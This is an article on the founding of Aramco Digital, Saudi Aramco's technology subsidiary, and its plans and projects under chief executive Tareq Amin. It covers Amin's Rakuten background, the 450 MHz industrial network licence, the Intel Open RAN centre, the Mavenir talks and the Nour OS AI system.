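# Aramco Digital: its founding by Saudi Aramco and its leadership under Tareq Amin

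## Why Aramco launched a technology subsidiary in January 2023

Aramco Digital is the technology subsidiary of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco launched it on 30 January 2023 to sell AI, cloud computing, connectivity and cybersecurity services to industry in Saudi Arabia and the wider Middle East and North Africa. Tareq Amin, who had built the Japanese company Rakuten's mobile network, became chief executive in October 2023. He left in May 2025 to run HUMAIN, a new state-backed AI company.

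The Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco. According to Walt (2024), in the Fortune article *Energy giant Saudi Aramco is betting on AI to thrive*, the state sold 1.5% of the company for $30 billion in 2019 and another 0.7% for $11.2 billion in June 2024. Shortly before the second sale, it moved a further 8% of the shares, worth $164 billion, to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), its sovereign wealth fund. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco's board (Newsio, 2024).

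Vision 2030 is the government's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Walt notes that Aramco's profits largely fund the PIF. The state is therefore using oil money to prepare for a time when it earns less from oil. Aramco's accounts for 2022 show revenue of SAR 2,007 billion, about 99% of it from crude oil, gas, refined products and chemicals. Other revenue, which includes freight and services, was SAR 7 billion, roughly a third of one percent. TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, says Aramco created the new company partly to diversify beyond oil and gas.

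Many of Aramco Digital's announcements concern memoranda of understanding (MoUs). An MoU is a statement of intent that usually binds neither party to a deal, so a signed MoU is weak evidence that anyone later built anything. Some technical terms also recur. A private 5G network is a mobile network that serves one company or site, such as a refinery, rather than the public. Open RAN is a design for the radio part of a mobile network that uses standard interfaces so that parts from different makers can work together. A sovereign cloud keeps data, including metadata (the records of who sent what, and when), in one country and protected from foreign access. Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests.

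### The digital work Aramco already had

Finding oil takes a lot of computing. Survey crews send vibrations into the ground and record the echoes, and computers turn the recordings into a picture of the rock. Aramco does this with Dammam 7, a supercomputer it developed in Dhahran with the American manufacturer Cray and solutions, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms group stc. Aramco said the machine had a peak power of 55.4 petaflops, or 55,400 trillion calculations a second, and was among the ten most powerful computers in the world at its launch. According to Aramco's *A supercomputer for the subterranean*, work that used to take months can take days on Dammam 7, and some key algorithms run 40 times faster than on conventional hardware.

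In 2024, more than a year after the launch, Aramco hosted Walt on a tour in Dhahran. The company said its data scientists were capturing data from each oil well in real time, and that language models trained on years of well audits produced new ones within a day, where staff had once needed weeks. It also said that robots surveyed the desert and used AI to analyse the geology underneath, and that other tools looked for likely blockages and leaks in the pipelines. Aramco holds production records for each well that go back more than eight decades, and an outside software company would struggle to match that training data.

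All of that served Aramco's own fields. Aramco already sold digital services to other companies through CNTXT, a separate venture with the Norwegian industrial software company Cognite. The partnership began with a 2019 memorandum of understanding between Aramco and Aker, Cognite's majority owner, and Cognite (2022) announced the launch of CNTXT in Riyadh on 19 June 2022. CNTXT resells Google Cloud in Saudi Arabia and is the exclusive reseller in the Middle East and North Africa of Cognite Data Fusion, software that combines data from a plant's machines and systems.

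Aramco's accounts for the end of 2022 show a 51% stake in Middle East Cloud and Digital Transformation Company Limited. CST (2023), the Saudi communications regulator, gives this as CNTXT's legal name and describes CNTXT as Google Cloud's exclusive partner in the Kingdom. The accounts class the company as a joint venture rather than a subsidiary, which means that the partners share control despite Aramco's majority. Aramco also owns shares in Cognite, CNTXT's main software supplier, as CNTXT mentioned when it announced an agreement to provide services to Aramco.

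Seven months after CNTXT's launch, Aramco set up another company to bring cloud and AI services to Saudi industry. Aramco did not explain in its launch statements how the two would divide the market. The clearest difference is ownership. Aramco shares CNTXT with a partner and sells other firms' products through it, but it could keep everything a wholly owned company built or earned.

### The launch at the iktva forum

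Amin Nasser, Aramco's president and chief executive, announced Aramco Digital in Dhahran on the opening day of the seventh iktva forum. Iktva, short for "In-Kingdom Total Value Add", is Aramco's programme to push suppliers to produce and hire in Saudi Arabia. Its main measure is the share of procurement spending that stays in the country, which rose from 35% in 2015 to 63% in 2022. Aramco's *Sustainability Report 2023* puts it at 65% for the following year. The energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the forum that he hoped for 85% by 2030, according to Arab News' *Saudi Aramco signs agreements worth $7.2bn at iktva Forum* (2023).

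A local technology company suits that programme because buying software and computing abroad sends money out of the country, as importing valves does. The forum had also made digital technology one of its focus areas. Ahmad Al-Sa'adi, Aramco's executive vice president for technical services, presented the launch as part of the effort to build up local suppliers. Aramco described the new company as a wholly owned subsidiary that would speed up digital transformation in Saudi Arabia and the surrounding region. On the same day, Aramco announced more than 100 other agreements and MoUs, worth about $7.2 billion in total. These included deals with Zoom and Accenture, so Aramco had no plan to stop buying from foreign technology firms.

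Nasser gave the company three purposes: to strengthen Aramco's lead in AI for the energy industry, to spread digital innovation across Saudi industry, and to grow the Saudi digital economy through partnerships, projects and joint ventures. Aramco (2023) published these purposes the next day.

Nabil Al-Nuaim, Aramco's senior vice president for digital and information technology, gave a longer list of reasons at the same forum and talked mostly about Aramco rather than the country, which had been Nasser's main subject. In the version that Aramco (2023) published on 2 February, he called the subsidiary "the transformation engine of Saudi Aramco". He said it would improve Aramco's financial performance, create a new revenue stream, strengthen the company's position on climate change, add security and safety tools and prepare the workforce for digital work.

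### Serving the parent and selling to outsiders

The two accounts imply different businesses, though a company could in principle pursue both by serving an anchor customer while looking for others. Money that Aramco pays its own subsidiary is not new revenue for the group, because it cancels out in the consolidated financial statements. Such work benefits the group only if the subsidiary does it better or more cheaply than an in-house department or an outside vendor. The new revenue stream that Al-Nuaim promised could come only from other companies, which would want products that suit their own plants. Some would be Aramco's competitors, who might hesitate to give operating data to an Aramco company. Engineers working on Aramco's wells would also have less time to build products for outside customers.

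Aramco's *Working to meet the rising demand for digital solutions* instead describes Aramco Digital as "an independent company" pursuing global market leadership in AI and digital transformation. It is hard to see how a wholly owned subsidiary could be independent of its only shareholder, particularly when the subsidiary's own executive had just described it as the shareholder's engine.

Later events do not settle the question. In 2024 Walt found that Aramco was using Aramco Digital's Nour OS, an AI operating system for tasks such as finance, legal work and human resources, inside the company, and called the tools only "potentially marketable" outside it. Aramco Digital did sign ASMO as a customer, a separate procurement company but one that Aramco itself formed with the logistics group DHL. DHL reported that ASMO had agreed deals worth over SAR 300 million in total with Aramco Digital, SAP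 and Oracle, but did not give Aramco Digital's share.

Aramco also chose an outside contractor, rather than its subsidiary, to lead some of its most demanding computing work. In March 2026 it awarded solutions a SAR 1.39 billion contract for two high-performance computing systems for exploration and reservoir analysis, according to Saudi Gulf Projects' *Arabian Internet and Communications Services Company (solutions) Awarded $372.5 million Contract* (2026). Channel Post MEA's *Aramco and solutions by stc Launch $372.5M Supercomputer to Transform Upstream Operations* called it the largest investment in computing infrastructure in Aramco's history. The choice is not very surprising, since solutions had already worked on Dammam 7. Aramco advertised its subsidiary for cloud services, cybersecurity, AI applications and "smart plant" systems, but not for supercomputers.

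### The $1.9 billion

Nasser told the forum that Aramco was planning to invest $1.9 billion over the next three years, its biggest digital investment to date. Argaam (2023), a Saudi financial news site, gave the figure as SAR 1.9 billion, which is about $507 million at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar.

The dollar figure is almost certainly right. Aramco wrote on its own page that "Nearly $2 billion is expected to be invested", and Arab News quoted Nasser directly giving the same amount. Argaam most likely printed the right number with the wrong currency.

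It is less clear what the money was for. Nasser mentioned it together with the new company, but TRENDS MENA's *Aramco’s digitalization drive set to transform Saudi Arabia’s energy sector* reported it as spending "in the digital field", which could include projects elsewhere in Aramco. The $1.9 billion was planned spending that Aramco could easily afford. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to about $630 million a year, or 0.4% of the $161.1 billion that TM Forum gives as Aramco's net income for 2022.

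Aramco's accounts show little of what happened next. In the accounts for 2022, the note on events after the year's end includes the $2.65 billion purchase of Valvoline's lubricants business, which closed in March 2023, but does not mention Aramco Digital. That omission is consistent with the $1.9 billion being an intention and not yet a commitment. A year later, Aramco's *Annual Report 2023* listed the subsidiary with SAR 101 million (about $27 million) in cash, deposits and securities, and SAR 115 million (about $31 million) in financial liabilities. These year-end balances exclude equipment, salaries and anything Aramco paid for directly, so they do not show how much of the $1.9 billion it spent. They do show that the new company was not holding a large sum of cash at the end of its first year.

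### The founding date and the founder

Some descriptions of Aramco Digital give 2022 as its founding year, which fits the legal entity but not the public launch on 30 January 2023. The parties to a later joint venture gave the company's legal name as Global Digital Integrated Solutions Company in *M.11508*, a European Commission merger notice. Aramco's list of subsidiaries at 31 December 2022 already includes a company of that name, as a wholly owned information technology business with no financial assets or liabilities. Its exact registration date is missing from the record.

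Walt reports instead that Aramco's venture capital arm launched the company. That arm, Aramco Ventures, invests in start-ups and high-growth companies whose technology matters to the parent, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aramco Ventures*, so setting up a large operating company would be unusual for it. Aramco's announcement does not attribute any part of the launch to it, and the annual report for 2023 lists the digital company and Aramco Ventures Company separately, each as wholly owned. The list does not show whether there is an intermediate holding company, so it does not rule out some role for the venture arm. But Nasser and the head of digital and information technology were the executives who presented Aramco Digital, and Walt's phrase is most likely a mistake.

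### The Samsung memorandum and the months before Amin

The new company soon had a possible line of business in mobile networks. On 23 March 2023, Aramco signed a memorandum of understanding with Samsung Electronics on industrial 5G. The two companies wanted to "localize" the technology by building up a supply of it inside Saudi Arabia, starting with private networks for sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and manufacturing. Samsung (2023) described the document as non-binding and the plans as preliminary, and gave no sites, sums or dates. It listed Aramco as the signatory and mentioned Aramco Digital only as a recent launch with similar aims. Aramco Digital's own network projects came after Amin arrived.

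Al-Nuaim appeared with Nasser and two Samsung executives in the photograph of the signing. He was the executive most visibly in charge of the subsidiary in its first months, though Aramco's announcements at the time list only his title at the parent company and name no chief executive for Aramco Digital. Much later, when Ashraf AlTahini succeeded Al-Nuaim as chief executive, the company thanked Al-Nuaim for building the organisation since its inception, according to StrongYes' *Dr Ashraf AlTahini takes over as CEO of Aramco Digital*. The tribute supports the view that he led the work in 2023, but it is weak evidence of his formal post that year.

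Al-Nuaim's background was in Aramco, not the technology business. Entrepreneur's *Nabil A. Al-Nuaim* describes an electrical engineer with more than 30 years in energy and investment. He had run Aramco's Asian operations from 2015, headed the department that handled joint ventures and acquisitions, and become chief digital officer in May 2021. Nayef Al-Otaibi took over as chief digital officer on 1 January 2023, according to LEAP's *Nayef Al-Otaibi*, a speaker profile from a technology conference. Al-Nuaim spoke at the launch a month later as senior vice president, and he also spoke for Aramco as the customer when it signed its service agreement with CNTXT. Until Amin arrived in October, Al-Nuaim was therefore both the public face of a company that hoped to sell technology to Aramco and the executive responsible for Aramco's own technology.

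## Tareq Amin's appointment and how the company was organised

Amin came to Aramco Digital from telecoms and had no background in oil. LEAP's conference profile *Tareq Amin* lists a degree in electrical engineering and physics from Portland State University in Oregon, followed by posts at the American operator T-Mobile and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. He was then a senior vice president at Reliance Jio, an Indian operator that built a 4G network from scratch and became the market leader.

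In 2018 Amin met Mickey Mikitani, the head of the Japanese internet group Rakuten, at a trade fair in Barcelona. Mikitani recruited him the same year, according to 金子 (2023) in *楽天モバイル退任のタレック・アミン氏がコメント*, a report for the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Rakuten already ran an online shopping mall, a bank and a credit card business, and wanted to build a mobile network to compete with Japan's three large operators. Amin became chief technology officer of the mobile division.

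### The network at Rakuten Mobile

A mobile network consists mainly of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core network, which identifies subscribers, connects calls and routes data. Operators have traditionally bought both as dedicated equipment, which is designed for one job and runs only its manufacturer's software. To add a function, they often have to buy more equipment or wait for the manufacturer's upgrade.

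Rakuten ran these functions as software on general-purpose servers, the kind used in data centres. An antenna and a radio unit still pick up the phone's signal and turn it into digital data. Software on a server then does the processing that once required a dedicated box, and more software in the core checks the subscriber's account and sends the traffic on. Engineers can update many sites remotely and add capacity by starting more copies of a program. Rakuten combined this with Open RAN, which lets an operator mix equipment from different makers, though the operator then has to make all the parts work together itself.

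Software does not replace masts, antennas, cables or power supplies, so Rakuten still had a lot to build. By the end of 2022 it had more than 52,000 4G base stations and about 7,000 for 5G, according to TelecomTV's *Rakuten Mobile still struggling to attract customers*. Its 4G network had reached 96% of Japan's population that February, which Communications Today put at about four years ahead of the plan the communications ministry approved in 2018. Coverage on that scale is strong evidence that a fully virtualised network can work, which some in the industry had doubted.

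### Rakuten Mobile's losses

Rakuten Mobile added customers much more slowly than base stations. It ended 2022 with 5.06 million customers, including 4.49 million on its own network, while the market leader, NTT Docomo, had more than 87 million. Rakuten reported an operating loss of ¥492.8 billion (about $3.7 billion) for its mobile segment that year, on revenue of ¥368.7 billion. The loss was up from ¥421.2 billion in 2021, and Rakuten attributed it to the cost of building base stations.

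Amin had predicted that Rakuten Mobile would break even in 2023, but Rakuten left that forecast out of its 2022 results, according to Fierce Network's *Rakuten Mobile seems to back off its plans for 2023 breakeven*. Analysts at New Street Research had already called the previous quarter's mobile figures "shockingly bad". Fierce Network reported that the unit had by then spent $15.8 billion on equipment and construction, while its quarterly service revenue was $143.8 million.

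In the last quarter of 2022, the average customer paid ¥1,805 a month and the mobile segment lost about ¥113 billion. Covering that loss would have taken roughly 21 million more customers paying the same price, even if serving them had cost nothing.

Those figures come from the most expensive stage of the project, since an operator has to build a national network before it can fill it with customers. Rakuten had also only just stopped giving new customers a free year. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the mobile loss fell to ¥71.9 billion in January to March 2024, after Amin had left. In June 2026 Rakuten Symphony reported more than 10.36 million subscriptions in Japan and the Rakuten group's first operating profit in any first quarter since it entered the mobile business. The group's profit includes earnings from its bank and credit card businesses, so it does not show that the network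 had paid for itself.

### Rakuten Symphony and its customers

Rakuten launched Symphony in August 2021, with Amin as chief executive, to sell its network technology to other operators, companies and governments. Symphony offered software for the radio network and the core, the cloud system that both run on, and tools for operating them, according to The Fast Mode. The German company 1&1 agreed to use all of these products to build Europe's first fully virtualised mobile network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Rakuten Symphony Inc. to provide 4G and 5G infrastructure and platform solutions*.

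By the end of 2022 Symphony had 14 customers, the largest being 1&1, and annual revenue of $476 million. It was aiming for 40% growth in 2023, to about $666 million. But sales in the first half of the year fell 5% to $148 million, according to Telecom Review Americas (the same article also gives $143 million). Few new clients had signed up. Symphony said about 300,000 cell sites worldwide used its technology, but around 200,000 of them belonged to Rakuten Mobile. 1&1 was supposed to have 1,000 sites running by December 2022 but started 2023 with only a handful, largely because of trouble with its towers.

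1&1 was building a new network, as Rakuten had. Most operators already have a network, and any new software has to work with equipment that may be many years old. Amin admitted that gaps in Symphony's 4G products had slowed its sales to these operators. In TelecomTV's *What does Amin’s departure mean for Rakuten’s future?*, Patrick Lopez, founder of the consultancy Core Analysis, said Rakuten had also not convinced large established operators that one company could both run a network and supply others. Aramco Digital would face a similar problem with its parent's competitors.

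Amin therefore arrived with a strong record of building a network but a much weaker one of selling it to outsiders. Symphony had some business in Saudi Arabia before he moved there. The operators Salam and Zain KSA announced collaborations with it in 2023.

### The move to Saudi Arabia

Amin left Rakuten on 7 August 2023. The company told TelecomTV that he had gone for "personal reasons" (*Tareq Amin has left Rakuten*, 2023). Amin wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to concentrate on his children and would also take on new challenges. Mikitani became chief executive of Symphony, and Sharad Sriwastawa, Rakuten Mobile's chief technology officer, became its acting president.

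In mid-October Amin posted on X that his "next mission" was to contribute to a digital revolution in Saudi Arabia. Fierce Network's *Ex-Rakuten boss Tareq Amin fetches up in Saudi* reported on 16 October that he had not named an employer. Mobile World Live suggested he might be joining The Line, the planned desert city.

TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO* reported the appointment on 17 October. Amin had confirmed the job to the site over LinkedIn and said he would explain its scope after the official announcement. Aramco had not yet replied to questions. TelecomTV expected him to concentrate on private 5G networks and the collaboration with Samsung, which was a reasonable guess given his career and the memorandum Aramco had signed in March, but his own plan turned out to be broader.

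### The "Google of the Middle East" and the six units

Amin told Walt in 2024 that his instructions on joining were "to establish nothing less than the Google of the Middle East". This is his account of a private conversation, and the aim is more ambitious than the purposes Nasser had set out at the launch. The comparison is also loose, because Google makes most of its money from advertising to the public, while Aramco Digital planned to sell to industry. It better describes the intended scale of the company and the wish to own a platform on which other companies do business.

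Amin set out the plan in a late 2023 interview, which TM Forum published as *Aramco Digital’s Tareq Amin spells out platform service ambitions*. He recalled first asking Aramco what an oil and gas company had to do with digital technology. He came to see Aramco as one of the most digitised companies he had seen, and wanted to turn that experience into services for other businesses. Aramco Digital would have six units: cloud; connectivity; cybersecurity; data and AI; sustainability; and customer solutions and services.

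The cloud unit had the most clearly defined products. It would sell Google's and Oracle's cloud services in Saudi Arabia and offer a sovereign cloud. Amin thought the regional market was still young and that companies would like being able to rent extra computing when they needed it. TM Forum credits Aramco Digital with a joint venture to sell Google's services, but this is probably CNTXT, Aramco's older venture with Cognite. If so, the cloud unit would depend partly on a company that Aramco Digital had not created.

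Connectivity covered networks and related services for industrial sites. Amin had not settled how much infrastructure to build. He thought industry might be the best use for Open RAN and hoped to create an open-source community around it. The cybersecurity unit would sell the kind of protection Aramco had developed for itself. For data and AI, Amin pointed to Aramco's use of AI in exploration and drilling but described no product. Nour OS appeared the following March.

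Sustainability was the vaguest of the six, and Amin gave no details about it. Board member Margarete Schramböck had talked in September 2023 about helping industrial companies improve their processes and reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, which suggests software to measure and cut energy use.

The customer solutions unit was to be a consultancy, with specialists in oil and gas, energy, financial technology and connectivity who would look for problems in a client's business and plan how to fix them. For example, if a chemical plant kept losing production because its pumps failed without warning, a consultant might propose sensors on the pumps, a private network to carry the readings, cloud storage to hold them and an AI model to predict the next failure. This could produce sales for three other units. The client would have reason to be careful, though, since a consultant who works for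 the seller is likely to recommend the seller's products.

### How an industrial marketplace differs from a telecom operator

"We're not thinking like a telco," Amin told TM Forum. He wanted to create "an industrial marketplace for connectivity" and make Aramco Digital the Middle East's only platform company. The new ideas would be in ordering, billing and the marketplace itself, which would operate above the physical networks and independently of them.

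A telecom operator spends most of its money on rights to radio frequencies and on masts before it can sell access. The network costs almost as much to run half empty as full, so the operator makes money only if enough customers join. Rakuten Mobile did not have enough customers in its early years.

A marketplace would connect buyers with suppliers. A factory might order a private network from one company, cloud storage from another and security monitoring from a third, through one website and with one bill. The suppliers would own the equipment, and the marketplace would keep part of each payment. Amin did not publish any prices. As a hypothetical example, if the factory spent SAR 1 million a year and the marketplace kept 10%, the marketplace would earn SAR 100,000. The suppliers would receive the other SAR 900,000 and pay for the equipment from it. The marketplace would risk less on each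 customer than if it owned the equipment, but it would also earn much less.

The marketplace's main difficulty is getting started, because suppliers and buyers each have little reason to join before the other does. Aramco could help in a way few owners could, by buying the services it needs through the marketplace and encouraging its many suppliers to do the same. Saudi telecom operators might be less keen, because they would be handing their direct relationship with industrial customers, and a share of the revenue, to a potential rival.

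The plan also assumed that someone had already built the networks. A remote gas plant may have no private 5G supplier to choose from, so a marketplace would not help it until someone paid to build the masts. By October 2024, Schramböck was saying that Aramco Digital had a licence to develop its own industrial 5G network, according to Arab News' *Aramco Digital aims to make Saudi Arabia a cybersecurity, AI leader*. The company could still run a marketplace, but building its own network would bring the construction costs that Amin's original idea avoided.

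### Executives and the board

Amin said that his team came from oil and gas rather than telecoms. He considered this an advantage because they thought about how to solve a problem without first worrying about 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. People who have worked in a refinery know what it needs, but anyone building an industrial network still has to take account of 3GPP's standards, because they let phones, sensors and base stations from different makers communicate. Amin himself supplied much of the telecoms experience.

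Few of the managers under him had a public profile. One who did was Nael AlGhanem. LEAP's *Nael AlGhanem* lists him as head of products portfolios in March 2024. He had more than 15 years' experience as a technology architect, mainly in cloud systems, automation and connectivity, so Amin's description did not fit everyone. Company announcements and conference profiles name no executive who followed Amin from Rakuten, though engineers and middle managers could have moved without an announcement.

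Schramböck was on the board before Amin arrived. Arab News' *Saudi is currently on a path of rapid transformation* (2023) introduced her as a member on 15 September. She had been Austria's minister for digital and economic affairs and, before that, chief executive of the country's largest telecom operator, A1 Telekom Austria, so the board already had some telecoms experience. Her CV in the Drucker Forum's *Dr. Margarete Schramboeck* lists the $1.9 billion investment under her Aramco Digital post, and she spoke to Arab News of a budget "allocated to Aramco Digital". Both make it more likely that Aramco meant at least part of the money for the subsidiary. In 2024 she said that she wanted to bring medium-sized European automation companies to Saudi Arabia, and that some of them knew little about the country or did not dare to come.

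Al-Nuaim seems to have stayed at Aramco while Amin ran the subsidiary. Artefact's *Nabil Al Nuaim*, a later speaker profile, calls him the "founding leader" behind Aramco Digital's launch and says he moved from senior vice president at Aramco to chief executive of the subsidiary. His work as senior vice president covered cybersecurity and an AI programme that produced the large language model Metabrain. Aramco, Amin's most obvious customer, thus had its own large technology department, whose work overlapped with at least two of his six units.

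### Cyberani

Cyberani is Aramco Digital's cybersecurity subsidiary. Its services for companies and government agencies include security operations centres, where staff monitor clients' computer systems around the clock for attacks. In March 2024 its chief executive, Saeed Al Saeed, signed an alliance with the French defence and technology group Thales, according to Defence Procurement International's *Cyberani and Thales enter a strategic alliance to strengthen Saudi Arabia’s cybersecurity* (2024). Cyberani had its own chief executive and brand, but Aramco Digital did not explain how Cyberani and the cybersecurity unit in Amin's plan divided their work. The simplest reading is that Cyberani did most of the unit's selling.

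Cyberani had close ties to its parent. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Aramco to develop and commercialise cybersecurity technology (Cyberani, 2024). This fitted the subsidiary's original purpose well, since Aramco had built expensive defences for itself and Cyberani could look for other buyers.

Aramco Digital owned Cyberani, but three of the four board members Cyberani listed by 2026, after Amin's time, were executives of the parent company, Aramco. They included the chairman, Abdulaziz Al-Shafi, who was also Aramco's chief information security officer. The fourth member was Mohammed Makhdoum, Aramco Digital's chief operating officer.

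### How many people worked there

Aramco Digital has not published a reliable headcount. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates in *How many employees work at Aramco Digital?* that there were 221 employees at the end of 2023, 381 a year later and 437 in the first quarter of 2025, shortly before Amin left. By these estimates, the staff roughly doubled while he was in charge.

The estimates have some obvious faults. The rise from 221 to 381 is 72%, but Revelio gives it as 23.6%. Its figures also imply that Aramco Digital had 157 employees at the end of 2022, a month before the public launch. These might have been Aramco staff who later transferred and backdated their online profiles, or people whom Revelio assigned to the wrong company. Revelio also places 36 employees in sub-Saharan Africa in 2026, with a median salary of $3,000, which is odd for a company that sells mainly to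 Saudi industry.

Apps Run The World, a database for software salespeople, lists around 100 employees but does not explain the figure. The two estimates are too far apart to average. Aramco Digital probably had a few hundred employees under Amin, a small number for six lines of business unless it relied heavily on partners and the parent company's staff.

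## What Aramco Digital set out to build, January 2024 to May 2025

Aramco Digital depended on foreign partners for most of what it announced under Amin. Its projects fell into three groups: industrial networks, cloud services and software, and computing for AI.

### The Open RAN centre with Intel

On 15 January 2024, Aramco Digital and Intel announced plans to set up Saudi Arabia's first Open RAN development centre. Engineers from both companies would work there on mobile network technology, and Saudi staff would get training and practical experience. Intel was an obvious partner because its chips dominated the small Open RAN market. The announcement, published in IEEE ComSoc's *Aramco Digital and Intel establish Open RAN Development Center in Saudi Arabia*, gives 2024 as the planned start of operations but no budget or staff numbers. In November 2024, Data Center Dynamics still described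 the centre as planned. Neither company seems to have announced an opening since, so it may never have opened.

The announcement met some scepticism. Light Reading's *Saudi Aramco has slim open RAN chance in shrinking 5G market* gave several reasons why a new supplier would struggle. The research firm Omdia estimated that worldwide sales of radio network equipment fell 11% in 2023, to about $40.2 billion. Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia together spent about $32 billion on research and development in 2022, while all of Aramco spent $806 million in the first nine months of 2023, nearly all of it probably on energy. (The $32 billion overstates the gap somewhat, since it covers everything those companies make, including Huawei's phones.)

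Operators also seemed to prefer buying most of an Open RAN network from one company, which saves them from combining the parts themselves and makes clear who has to fix a fault. The American operator AT&T had recently agreed a $14 billion deal with Ericsson under the Open RAN label. Light Reading added that many countries would rather support their own suppliers, and that Saudi Arabia's reputation would put off some Western buyers.

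Amin had told TM Forum a few months earlier that industry might be the best use for open designs, which suggests a way around some of these problems. He did not explain why, but there are plausible reasons. A refinery needs far fewer base stations than a national operator and may have no old mobile network that the new one must work with. Aramco could also be the first customer. This answers the worries about reputation and operators' habits fairly well, as long as Aramco Digital sells mainly at home. The parts would still have to be fitted together, and a refinery has fewer network engineers to do that than a phone company. Industrial sites would also have to buy a lot of equipment to pay for developing a new product line.

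### The 450 MHz licence

Aramco Digital made more progress with radio spectrum. On 6 June 2024 the regulator CST announced that the company had qualified for a specialised network licence in the 450 MHz band (CST, 2024). On 29 October CST announced that it had granted the licence, which CST's governor presented to Nasser at a conference (CST, 2024). The licence lets Aramco Digital serve sectors such as manufacturing, oil and gas, transport and logistics over a network separate from the public ones.

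Low frequencies suit large industrial sites because they carry further and pass through walls more easily. In open space, with equivalent antennas, received signal strength falls with the square of the frequency, so a 450 MHz signal arrives about 60 times as strong as one at 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency. An operator can cover a long pipeline with fewer base stations, as Middle East AI News' *Aramco to launch national network for industrial IoT & edge AI* also points out.

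The drawback is limited capacity. The regulator, CST, offered 5 MHz in each direction in its *Award of a 450 MHz Radio License for a Specialized Radio Network* (2023), while a 5G operator may have 100 MHz in a single band. The rules require the licence holder to offer two standard data services, one with a speed of at least 200 kilobits a second and the other at least 1 megabit a second. The faster service must include at least 500 megabytes a month, which a device running constantly at 1 megabit a second would use up in a little over an hour.

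That is plenty for a pump that reports its temperature every minute or a worker with a two-way radio, but not for a plant full of cameras sending continuous video. The regulator, then called CITC and later renamed CST, had mostly low-data uses in mind. Its 2022 consultation, *Award of a 450 MHz Radio License for a Specialized Radio Network*, lists remote control of machinery, critical communications and industrial sensors.

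CST counted more than 150 organisations with private radio networks in Saudi Arabia and hoped that many would move to the new network. The existing networks served about 200,000 users, around 30% of them in oil and gas, and were used mainly for voice. The rules oblige the licence holder to make an offer to any potential user in the country, so Aramco Digital could not reserve the network for Saudi Aramco.

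The licence runs for 20 years and costs SAR 9 million (about $2.4 million) a year. The 2023 rules name 44 industrial and economic cities as the first areas to serve and require blanket coverage of some of them by 31 October 2025. The network has to work 99.9% of the time, which allows just under nine hours of failure a year. If a holder misses its commitments, CST can fine it up to the amount of the annual fee or revoke the licence. Some of these terms may have changed before the award, because CST later dated the competition to March 2024.

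Amin wanted to run the radio network's software on Aramco Digital's own cloud and sell industrial applications over the network, according to RCR Wireless' *Aramco Digital gets 450 MHz licence to serve Saudi Industry 4.0 sector*. RCR Wireless could not tell whether the company would build one national network or let individual sites use the frequencies for their own networks.

Aramco Digital chose to build a national network, but progress was slow. Arab News' *Aramco Digital to launch National Industrial Network on 450 MHz band* (January 2026) reported that the company was still preparing the launch more than a year after CST granted the licence. Amin had therefore left the company with a valuable licence but no commercial service. The intended uses had grown to include video monitoring and self-driving vehicles. With so little spectrum, those would work only if the devices processed most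 of their data themselves and sent short messages, or used a second, faster network. Aramco Digital did plan to sell radios with on-board data processing.

### The talks with Mavenir

Aramco Digital still needed network software, and in November 2024 it was considering buying a stake in Mavenir, an American developer of software for mobile networks. Reuters' *Saudi Aramco unit in talks to invest $1bn* reported that Aramco Digital might invest about $1 billion at a valuation of about $3 billion. That would have bought a third of Mavenir, or a quarter if the valuation excluded the new money. Reuters' sources expected the deal to be signed by the end of the year but cautioned that it might fail. The two companies were also discussing a $200 million joint venture in the Middle East, according to Mobile World Live.

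The purchase would have equaled more than half of Aramco's planned $1.9 billion. It would have given Aramco Digital a stake in an established developer whose products resembled what Amin had built at Rakuten.

Mavenir badly needed the money. It had about $17 million in cash at the end of July 2024 and could borrow roughly $32 million more, but it had to repay a $133 million loan in January 2025. The rating agency S&P Global did not believe Mavenir could repay it. S&P blamed weak revenue from important customers and the high cost of developing Open RAN products, which somewhat supports Light Reading's argument.

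The deal fell through, according to TelecomTV's *Mavenir grabs a financial lifeline, doubles down on mobile core* and Fierce Network's *Mavenir sails on with new financing, AI focus*, neither of which gives a reason. Mavenir (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had completed a rescue with its lenders, which removed more than $1.3 billion of debt and brought in $300 million of new financing. Its existing owner, Siris, kept control. Mavenir also stopped making radio hardware and concentrated on software for the core network. Its chief executive told Fierce Network that Open RAN was only about 10% of the business.

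### Cloud services and the nawat marketplace

Arab News' *CNTXT named Google Cloud Platform's exclusive KSA reseller* (2023) reported that CNTXT, not Aramco Digital, had the right to resell Google's cloud services in Saudi Arabia, so any sales are little evidence of how Aramco Digital's own business did. There is no public record of customers or revenue during Amin's time for the other parts of his cloud plan, Oracle resale and the sovereign cloud.

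The evidence for a cloud service at industrial sites is slightly better. Ismail (2025), in *Aramco Digital, Armada, Microsoft launch world's 1st industrial cloud in Kingdom*, reported in February 2025 that Aramco Digital had launched an "industrial distributed cloud" with Microsoft and Armada, an American company. It places computers close to the machinery so that not all the data has to go to a distant data centre. If a camera detects a gas leak, for example, a computer on site can raise the alarm even when the outside connection is down. The launch was at Aramco's own sites, so it showed that the parent company would use the service but not that other companies would pay for it.

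Amin had talked since 2023 about a marketplace called Nawat. By June 2024 he described it as an app store for industry, where software companies would list their products and businesses would pay for them as a service. In September he added AI computing to the planned offerings.

Aramco Digital did not publish the number of sellers, customers or orders on nawat, so it is hard to tell how much anyone bought there. When the AI data centre opened in February 2025, Aramco Digital's American partner, Groq, offered the computing through its own online service, GroqCloud, and did not mention nawat in the announcement. That is a bad sign for the marketplace, since the data centre was the most prominent product Amin had promised to sell there.

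### Nour OS and Metabrain

Aramco Digital introduced its AI system, Nour OS, in March 2024 with about 12 uses, according to Walt. Despite the name, descriptions of it fit a layer on top of other office software better than an operating system like Windows. A user would ask for something in ordinary language, and the system would do it without the user having to open each program.

In September 2024 Amin presented such a system, this time called Norous, at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. Arab News' *AI to transform workspace with new model created by Aramco Digital* (2024) describes an AI model that takes spoken commands, such as to schedule meetings or show the week's calendar. If asked for the structure of a new start-up, it would draw an organisation chart instead of answering in text. Groq was to supply the computing power.

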